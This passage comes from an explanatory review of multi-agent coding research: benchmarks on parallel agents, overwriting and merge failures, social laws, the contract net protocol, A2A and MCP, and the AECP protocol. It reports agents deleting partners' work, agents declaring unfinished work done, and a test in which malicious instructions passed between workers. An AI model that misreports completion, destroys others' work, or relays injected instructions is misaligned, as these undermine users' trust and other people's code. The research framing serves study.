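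Among parallel teams running on Opus 4.8, 58% of the failures on contradictory pairs were integration failures, and nearly all of these involved a merge conflict. Failures on complementary pairs were often less visible. In 53% of them, the changes merged without a conflict but used different names or different forms of data.

The success rates of individual agents also suggest that the parts often failed to fit together. When unaware agents worked on contradictory pairs, the agent with the first request passed its own tests 68% of the time and the agent with the second 92%, but both requests worked in the combined result only 16% of the time. If the agents' successes were independent and the parts always fitted together, that rate would have been 0.68 × 0.92 = 63%, almost exactly the rate for one agent handling both requests.

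The researchers also let each agent run the tests for its own part while it worked. Each agent then passed its tests 98% of the time, so both parts were correct in at least 96% of pairs, but the combined program worked in only 38%. When a single agent had all the tests, its success rose from 62% to 98%. Most of its earlier failures therefore came from misjudging details that the tests required, such as where a piece of logic belonged or what a function should return, rather than from a lack of programming skill.

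The low scores for parallel work may exaggerate the integration problem because of how the researchers combined the changes. They tried applying both sets of changes, merging them with Git, and using the merging model from CooperBench, which its developers had trained only to fix trivial conflicts. They counted a success if any of these worked. They didn't give conflicts to a capable coding agent that knew both requests, as a software team might.

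### Why edit history led to more overwriting

Hand-offs can fail when the second agent removes the first agent's work. Mediratta and colleagues counted a hand-off as an overwrite if the second agent deleted at least half of the lines that the first had just added. This happened in 23% of hand-offs on contradictory pairs and 5% on complementary pairs.

Access to the edit history, which showed who had made each change, doubled the share of overwrites from 15% to 30%. The researchers had expected it to make agents more careful. When agents took four turns, the share of runs in which an agent restored lines that its partner had removed also rose, from 15% to 39%.

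The agents' transcripts suggest why. Without the history, the second agent sometimes treated the first agent's code as part of the existing program and built on it. With the history, it saw that another agent had recently made changes, compared them with its own request, and often concluded that they were a failed attempt at the same job. The history also made it easier for agents to restore their own earlier versions. The second agent did not know the purpose of the first agent's changes, which the first agent could have recorded in a sentence beside its code.

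### What kind of common interest the agents had

In both benchmarks, teams failed even though both requests could have succeeded. Whether the agents had a common interest depends on what each was trying to achieve. For example, Ann's agent might care only about her request, and Bob's only about his.

| Final program | Payoff to Ann's agent | Payoff to Bob's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both requests work | 1 | 1 |
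| Only Ann's works | 1 | 0 |
| Only Bob's works | 0 | 1 |
| Neither works | 0 | 0 |

Neither agent can do better than when both requests work, so neither gains from a failure. But they rank the outcomes differently, because each would rather its own request survive. They have a common interest only in the loosest sense, that their separate tasks can all succeed. Ann's agent also doesn't care whether Bob's request works once Ann's does, so preserving his code is a case of costless helping, or very nearly one.

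CooperBench is closer to a true common-interest game. The agents knew they were teammates and succeeded or failed together, although each may have cared mostly about its own feature. In 14 of the tasks that Du and colleagues excluded, the features were hard to reconcile. For example, one feature kept an image read-only when saving it to a new file, while the other made the new file writable by default. These cases are too few to explain the results.

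The overwrites are good evidence that agents can do harm without gaining from it. When the second agent overwrote the first agent's work, the first request succeeded in 37% of runs, compared with 73% otherwise, while the second agent's own success rate stayed about the same. Pairs with overwrites may have been harder to begin with, which could explain part of the drop.

The results for unaware agents tell us less about motives, because even an agent that cared equally about both requests couldn't have protected one it didn't know existed. Revealing the partner's request raised Opus 4.8's success to 56%, but the agents were also told to solve both problems together, so it is unclear whether they had mainly lacked information or a sense of responsibility for the other request. Researchers could separate these explanations by revealing the request while leaving each agent responsible only for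 its own.

### Whether one agent or a sequence is enough

If two agents do worse than one, a developer who controls both can use just one. This is usually sensible on tasks as small as those in CooperBench. GPT-5.5 needed a median of 3 minutes 50 seconds alone and 3 minutes 26 seconds as two equal partners, and the team with a lead was slower than either. The single agent ran on busier machines, so it would probably have taken less time on equally busy ones. Mediratta and colleagues cite a study by Yubin Kim and others which found that collaboration can help less as individual agents become more capable.

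Larger jobs can gain more from parallel work, but the gain depends heavily on how the work is divided. *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026) compares agents that work in sequence with a method that keeps closely related code together and lets agents start as soon as the files they depend on are ready. This method raised the average pass rate from 20.1% to 34.1%, in about half the time and at about two-thirds of the cost. Dividing the work simply by file raised the pass rate only to 23.3% and cost 60% more than working in sequence.

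A single agent can also lose track of a job with many parts. *WideSWE* (2026) consists of 120 real changes that each affect several code repositories, and the best of seven configurations completed 42.5% of them. Agents missed necessary changes or left work unfinished. Handling the repositories independently recovered some of the omitted work but didn't raise the overall success rate.

When requests come from separate owners, it may not be possible to give them all to one agent. Mediratta and colleagues argue that a central agent would become a bottleneck in a project with thousands of developers, and that having agents work one after another would be just as impractical, since the last of 100 agents would have to wait for the other 99.

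Only agents whose changes interact need to wait for one another, so this argument against sequences is weaker than it first appears. Suppose 100 agents each change one of 1,000 functions, chosen at random. Of the 4,950 pairs of agents, on average only about five would choose the same function. The number would be higher in practice, because real changes are concentrated in busy parts of a program, but most agents could still work at the same time. Locks like those used by Carlini's compiler team make agents wait only where their tasks overlap, but they don't catch the complementary failures, in which agents edit different places and disagree about a name.

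Agents can also write code in parallel and combine it in sequence, as the GPT-5.5 teams with a lead did. Their changes conflicted in almost 80% of pairs, but they still solved more tasks than one agent because the lead repaired most of the conflicts. The lead typically spent another two minutes on repairs after the other agent had finished, about as long as the other agent had spent on its whole feature. Much of the time saved by dividing the work therefore went into combining it, as research on coordination neglect would predict.

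### How common these failures are

In 2025, before either benchmark appeared, Mert Cemri and colleagues identified 14 ways in which teams of language-model agents fail. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) lists the three groups these fall into: poor specification of the task or the agents' roles, misalignment between agents, and failure to verify the result. Most of the failures in CooperBench and ParallACT are of the second kind, although better checks would have caught many of them.

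Only two of the 27 papers that Albayaydh and colleagues reviewed were mainly about coordination between agents. This is only modest evidence that researchers have neglected coordination, because the review covered failures of language-model agents in general and was not meant to count every study.

The benchmarks can't show how often agents fail in this way in real work. Khatua and colleagues deliberately chose features likely to overlap. Mediratta and colleagues kept contradictory pairs only if an ordinary merge couldn't combine the individual solutions, and complementary pairs only if neither solution was enough by itself. They say that ParallACT doesn't estimate how common such conflicts are. They also mention a study by Haocheng Xia, Eugene Wu and Yongjoo Park in which two agents working in parallel on the web framework Django interfered with each other in most tasks, but that result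 also comes from a benchmark.

Du and colleagues describe one incident from real research work at the AI company Prime Intellect. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol noticed unexpected changes to shared code and suspected that its own subagents were interfering. It then told the agents advising it not to change any files, only to read them. One suspected case doesn't show how often such interference happens, but companies that run many coding agents could estimate this from their own records. They could count how often changes that passed their tests separately failed after merging, and how many of those failures involved two agents.

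## Rules and protocols fixed in advance

Many of the coding agents' failures happened because nobody had decided certain things before the work began, such as which agent owned a contested function or what to call a shared field. A designer can make some of these decisions in advance by setting a rule that every agent follows or a format that every message uses. But fixed rules also prevent some useful actions, and the designer has to write them before knowing exactly what the agents will face.

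### Traffic laws for robots

*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) uses the example of a Stanford building where about 100 mobile robots, programmed by different members of the department, were to move around. No single person could write all the programs, and anyone who tried would have to revise them whenever a robot joined or left. Without common rules, though, the robots might have to negotiate at nearly every step. The paper proposes social laws, which are restrictions that every programmer obeys and can assume the others obey. For example, if all robots keep to the right of a path, they never meet head-on and don't need to negotiate.

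Formally, a social law is a list of actions with the conditions under which each is forbidden. The designer also lists the situations an agent may want to reach, such as standing at a particular shelf. A law is useful if an agent that obeys it has a plan for getting from any of these situations to any other, whatever the other law-abiding agents do. A ban on all movement would prevent every collision, but it isn't useful because no robot could reach its shelf.

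Shoham and Tennenholtz designed several laws for robots on a square grid. Under the crudest one, all robots keep moving along a single loop that passes through every square. They never collide, even if they can't see one another, but on a 100-by-100 grid a robot that wants to reach the square just behind it has to take 9,999 steps.

A better law works for robots that can see the squares next to them. It divides the grid into blocks separated by one-way lanes that alternate in direction. At a junction, the robot that arrived first goes first, and if two arrive together, the one moving along a column goes first. Inside a block, robots follow a prescribed pattern. If there are few robots for the size of the grid, a trip that would take *t* steps on an empty grid takes at most about *t* + 2*n*. A trip of *n* steps can therefore take about three times as long, but the robots never need to negotiate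 and can still plan their own routes.

### Finding a law that works

Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law is NP-complete in general, which means that no known method is fast in every case. This matters less than it would for route planning, because a designer needs to find a law only once. The problem also becomes manageable if an agent's state consists of a few separate components, such as its location and the position of its arm, and only a few laws affect each component. People can also often recognize a good law without solving the general problem. For example, they can see that keeping right helps without simulating every route.

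These results assume that every agent obeys. Tennenholtz (1998) points out that obeying some laws might be irrational when agents have different designers. Keeping right can sustain itself as a convention, since a robot that keeps left while the others keep right only risks a collision. But the better grid law also makes robots pause inside a block while others finish, which saves energy because restarting uses more of it. A programmer who cared only about speed could gain by leaving out the pause, so that rule may need enforcement.

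Social laws can also require help. Shoham and Tennenholtz suggest that robots in a workshop should return shared tools to their places and tell the others where a tool is. An indifferent helper has no reason to break such a rule. In the simulated company, explicit instructions of this kind made most models share more.

### The contract net

Traffic laws keep robots out of one another's way but don't decide who does which job. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) introduced a procedure for assigning jobs, modelled on the way companies award contracts. In Smith's main example, a network of computers tracks vehicles over a large area. Some of the computers can analyse signals but have no sensors, while others have sensors but little computing power.

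1. **Announce.** A node with a task becomes its manager and broadcasts a short description. The description states who may bid, what a bid must contain and when bidding closes. Node 25 wants signals from area A, so it invites bids only from nodes there that have sensors.
2. **Bid.** Each eligible node ranks the announcements it receives. A sensor node prefers the nearest manager, so it waits until just before the deadline in case a nearer one appears. It then sends its position and a list of its sensors.
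3. **Award.** The manager chooses bidders that together cover its area with a suitable mix of sensors. Node 42 offers three sensors, and node 25 gives it a contract for two of them.
4. **Report.** The contractor sends its results, either in stages or all at once. If it fails, the manager can announce the task again.

No node is permanently in charge. A node can manage one task while working on another, and a contractor can split up its task and invite bids for the parts. Like a lock, the procedure keeps agents from picking the same task by accident. With a lock, the first agent to claim a task gets it, whereas a manager can choose the best-suited agent, though this takes more messages and more waiting.

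Bids are binding, and a node can have several open at once, so it may win several contracts and have to queue them while other nodes are idle. Smith considered letting nodes refuse contracts, but this would add at least one message to every transaction. If no node bids, the manager can ask the nodes to report immediately whether they are busy, ineligible or giving other tasks priority. It can then use the answers to decide whether to wait or relax its requirements.

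Smith recommended the protocol for problems that divide into relatively independent parts. If two contractors write functions that have to use the same name for a field, no step of the protocol makes them agree on that name. The protocol has a slot for each kind of information, but the user still has to decide what to put in each slot.

### Messages defined by beliefs

In the 1990s, researchers tried to standardize more of what agents' messages mean. The two best-known results were KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language) and FIPA-ACL, a later language from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents. Both mark a message's purpose separately from its content, using types such as "ask-one" and "tell" in KQML or "request" and "inform" in FIPA-ACL. The sender can also name the vocabulary the content uses, so the receiver knows how to read it.

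FIPA defined these message types by what the sender believes and intends. An agent may inform another of a fact only if it believes the fact and doesn't think the other already has a view on it. In 1998 the computer scientist Munindar Singh objected that nobody outside the agent can check such conditions. Suppose Ann's agent informs Bob's that a file is ready, and it isn't. Ann's agent may have broken the standard by lying, or it may have followed the standard and been mistaken. Bob's agent can't tell which without inspecting the beliefs of Ann's agent, and researchers have no reliable way to list the beliefs of a language model.

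Singh proposed defining messages by public commitments instead. Ann's agent would then commit to the claim that the file is ready, and anyone who could open the file could check it. This suits agents with a common goal particularly well, because their false reports are more likely to be mistakes than lies, as with the coding agents that declared unfinished work done.

### What A2A and MCP settle

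The main current standards avoid the question of belief. Agent2Agent (A2A) covers messages between agents, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) covers an agent's access to tools and data. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) describes the aim as sparing businesses from building custom connections. If 20 companies connected their agents pair by pair, they would need 190 connections. With a common standard, each company would only have to support that standard.

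Google launched A2A in April 2025 and soon handed it to the Linux Foundation. The first stable version, 1.0, came out in March 2026, and over 150 organizations back the standard, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). In August, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation that already hosted MCP. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and the Agentic AI Foundation took it over in December 2025 (McCaffrey, 2026, *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*). MCP names its versions by date, and in September Granados (2026) still listed the 28 July version as the latest.

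*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that A2A treats every agent as a closed box. A client can't see another agent's model, memory, tools or plans. It sees only a public description of the agent, called an agent card, and the messages, status updates and results that the agent sends back.

| Question | What A2A provides |
|---|---|
| What can the other agent do? | An agent card at a fixed web address |
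| How should a request reach it? | A list of connection methods on the card, from which the client takes the first it supports |
| How far along is the task? | One of nine states, such as "working", "input required", "rejected" or "completed" |
| Do both agents mean the same thing by "delivery date"? | Nothing in the core standard |
| Which of two agents gives way? | Nothing |
| Is a task marked "completed" really finished? | Nothing beyond the agent's own report |

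The list of connection methods solves a matching game. Two agents may share several equally good methods, and the order on the card determines which one they use. The "input required" state gives an agent a standard way to ask for missing information, though the agent still has to notice that something is missing.

The lower half of the table covers most of what went wrong between the coding agents. Forkast, a news site, likewise notes that A2A doesn't ensure the quality of delegated work or resolve conflicts between agents. The Agentic AI Foundation recommends adding field-specific rules through extensions, which helps only if both agents support the same extension.

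The Model Context Protocol (MCP) settles similar questions for tools. In its July version, every request includes the protocol version and what the client can do, so a server doesn't have to keep track of earlier requests (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Long jobs get a handle that lets a client check on progress even after a crash. Lists of tools arrive in a consistent order so that clients can store them, and this order should also help agents that need to choose the same tool.

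Standards also have to change without breaking the agreement they created. Ghumare reports that almost every guide to A2A from 2025 is now wrong in its details. The address of the agent card has changed, for example, so a program that looks in the old place may find nothing. An agent can offer the old and new versions side by side, and a request that names no version is treated as using the old one. MCP's maintainers now wait at least twelve months between declaring a feature obsolete and removing it. These measures let users switch at different times and still understand one another.

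### Checking code against recorded promises

The Artifact-Exclusive Communication Protocol (AECP), from October 2026, goes further than A2A by checking some of the promises agents make. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed it for teams of agents that build a program from a written description. They had found that when such teams exchanged ordinary messages, they used 27% of their tokens exploring what another agent had already explored and 22% repairing incompatible decisions.

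Under AECP, a lead agent divides the program into modules and assigns them to workers. The workers can't message each other. They can only file two kinds of records with the harness, the software that carries out the agents' actions.

A knowledge record states a finding and identifies the part of the program it concerns. For example, a worker may discover that a function returns nothing when a user doesn't exist. When another worker opens that code, the harness shows it the finding, so the second worker doesn't have to remember an old message. The first worker can attach a small test, and the harness rejects the finding if the test disproves it.

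A contract record lists the functions and data types that a module will provide, with their names, inputs and outputs. The harness turns the record into placeholder code so others can start on modules that depend on the planned one. When the author submits the real module, the harness compares it with the contract and rejects the module if it can prove a mismatch. If the author changes the contract, workers who depend on the changed parts can't finish until they read the new version.

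Xue and colleagues tested five models on three benchmarks totaling 172 projects. Each team had three workers, and the score was the average share of hidden tests that the finished programs passed. AECP teams scored 52%, compared with 47% for a single agent and 41% for teams that could message freely. Teams whose workers were isolated until a manager merged their code scored 48%. The next table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.8 on the largest benchmark.

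| Arrangement | Tests passed | Time (seconds) | Output tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 65% | 868 | 7.5 |
| Team with free messages | 51% | 1,194 | 6.9 |
| Isolated workers and a manager | 66% | 1,753 | 10.5 |
| AECP | 68% | 775 | 10.1 |

AECP clearly beat free messages, but on this benchmark it scored only three points higher than one agent, a gap about as large as the variation between repeated runs. On another benchmark, a single Opus 4.8 agent scored 71% and the AECP team 70%. Across all models and benchmarks, AECP used 46% more tokens than one agent. A single agent was also the best choice for small projects. When the lead could choose the team's size, it assigned one worker to 39 of the 104 projects in the largest benchmark, which cut the average time by 19% without lowering the score.

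It is unclear which part of AECP matters most for quality. Xue and colleagues added the two kinds of records one at a time, but used this comparison to explain token savings, not differences in test results. The first step also gave the workers a shared workspace. The harness's contract checks did find violations, in at least one submission in 54% of projects.

The checks cover the code's form, not its behavior. A mix-up between seconds and milliseconds would pass, because both are numbers. The harness would catch a worker that promised a function and never wrote it, but it would miss one that promised an extra check inside a function and left it out, as happened between two agents in CooperBench. A worker can also read a revised contract and still fail to update its own code.

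Removing free messages also had a security benefit. In 20 test cases, Xue and colleagues gave one worker malicious instructions to pass on. With free messages, the instructions reached another worker in 19 cases and ended up in that worker's code in eight. With AECP, none reached another worker. But the compromised worker tried only to send ordinary messages, which AECP doesn't allow, so the test doesn't show what would happen if it hid instructions in the shared records.

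### Whether a small shared core is enough

Davidson and colleagues doubt that agents from different owners can rely on fixed protocols. Nobody can foresee every situation in which such agents will meet, and nobody could impose even a complete protocol on other people's agents. They conclude that agents will need to work out how to communicate as they go. AECP illustrates the difficulty of imposing a protocol, because it depends on a single harness that can reject any agent's work. Two companies would both have to accept that harness before their agents could use it.

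The argument about foresight is strongest against protocols that try to cover everything. A smaller protocol can leave most decisions to the agents. In *Minimal Social Laws*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998) looked for useful laws with as few restrictions as possible, so that an agent whose goals or abilities changed could adapt its behaviour without getting in the others' way. A rule to keep right, for instance, does not limit where a robot goes. Smith's protocol also had a small core, with a few types of message, a simple common language and a special character that marked the start of private code.

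Enforcement is also less of a problem when everyone gains by following the rule. Many direct competitors support A2A, though nobody could force them to. This is good evidence that companies will adopt common formats voluntarily, but much weaker evidence that they will accept rules that sometimes make their agents wait or do extra work, as the pause in the grid law did.

A small core of rules would probably need at least one that arbitrarily decides who goes first. Without it, each agent may wait for the other, as some did at a bridge in tests by Hayler and colleagues. A standard could give priority to the agent with the lower task number, without mentioning bridges. But if going first were valuable, companies would try to get low numbers, so someone neutral would have to assign them.

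The core could also specify that each request come with a test, which both agents could run when the work is done. The client could then check a report of "completed" even without a common harness, but only for what the test covers. Differences in meaning are harder to settle in advance. A standard can require a unit with every number, which would catch the confusion between seconds and milliseconds, but it can't list every word that two companies use differently, so agents would still have to ask each other what they mean.
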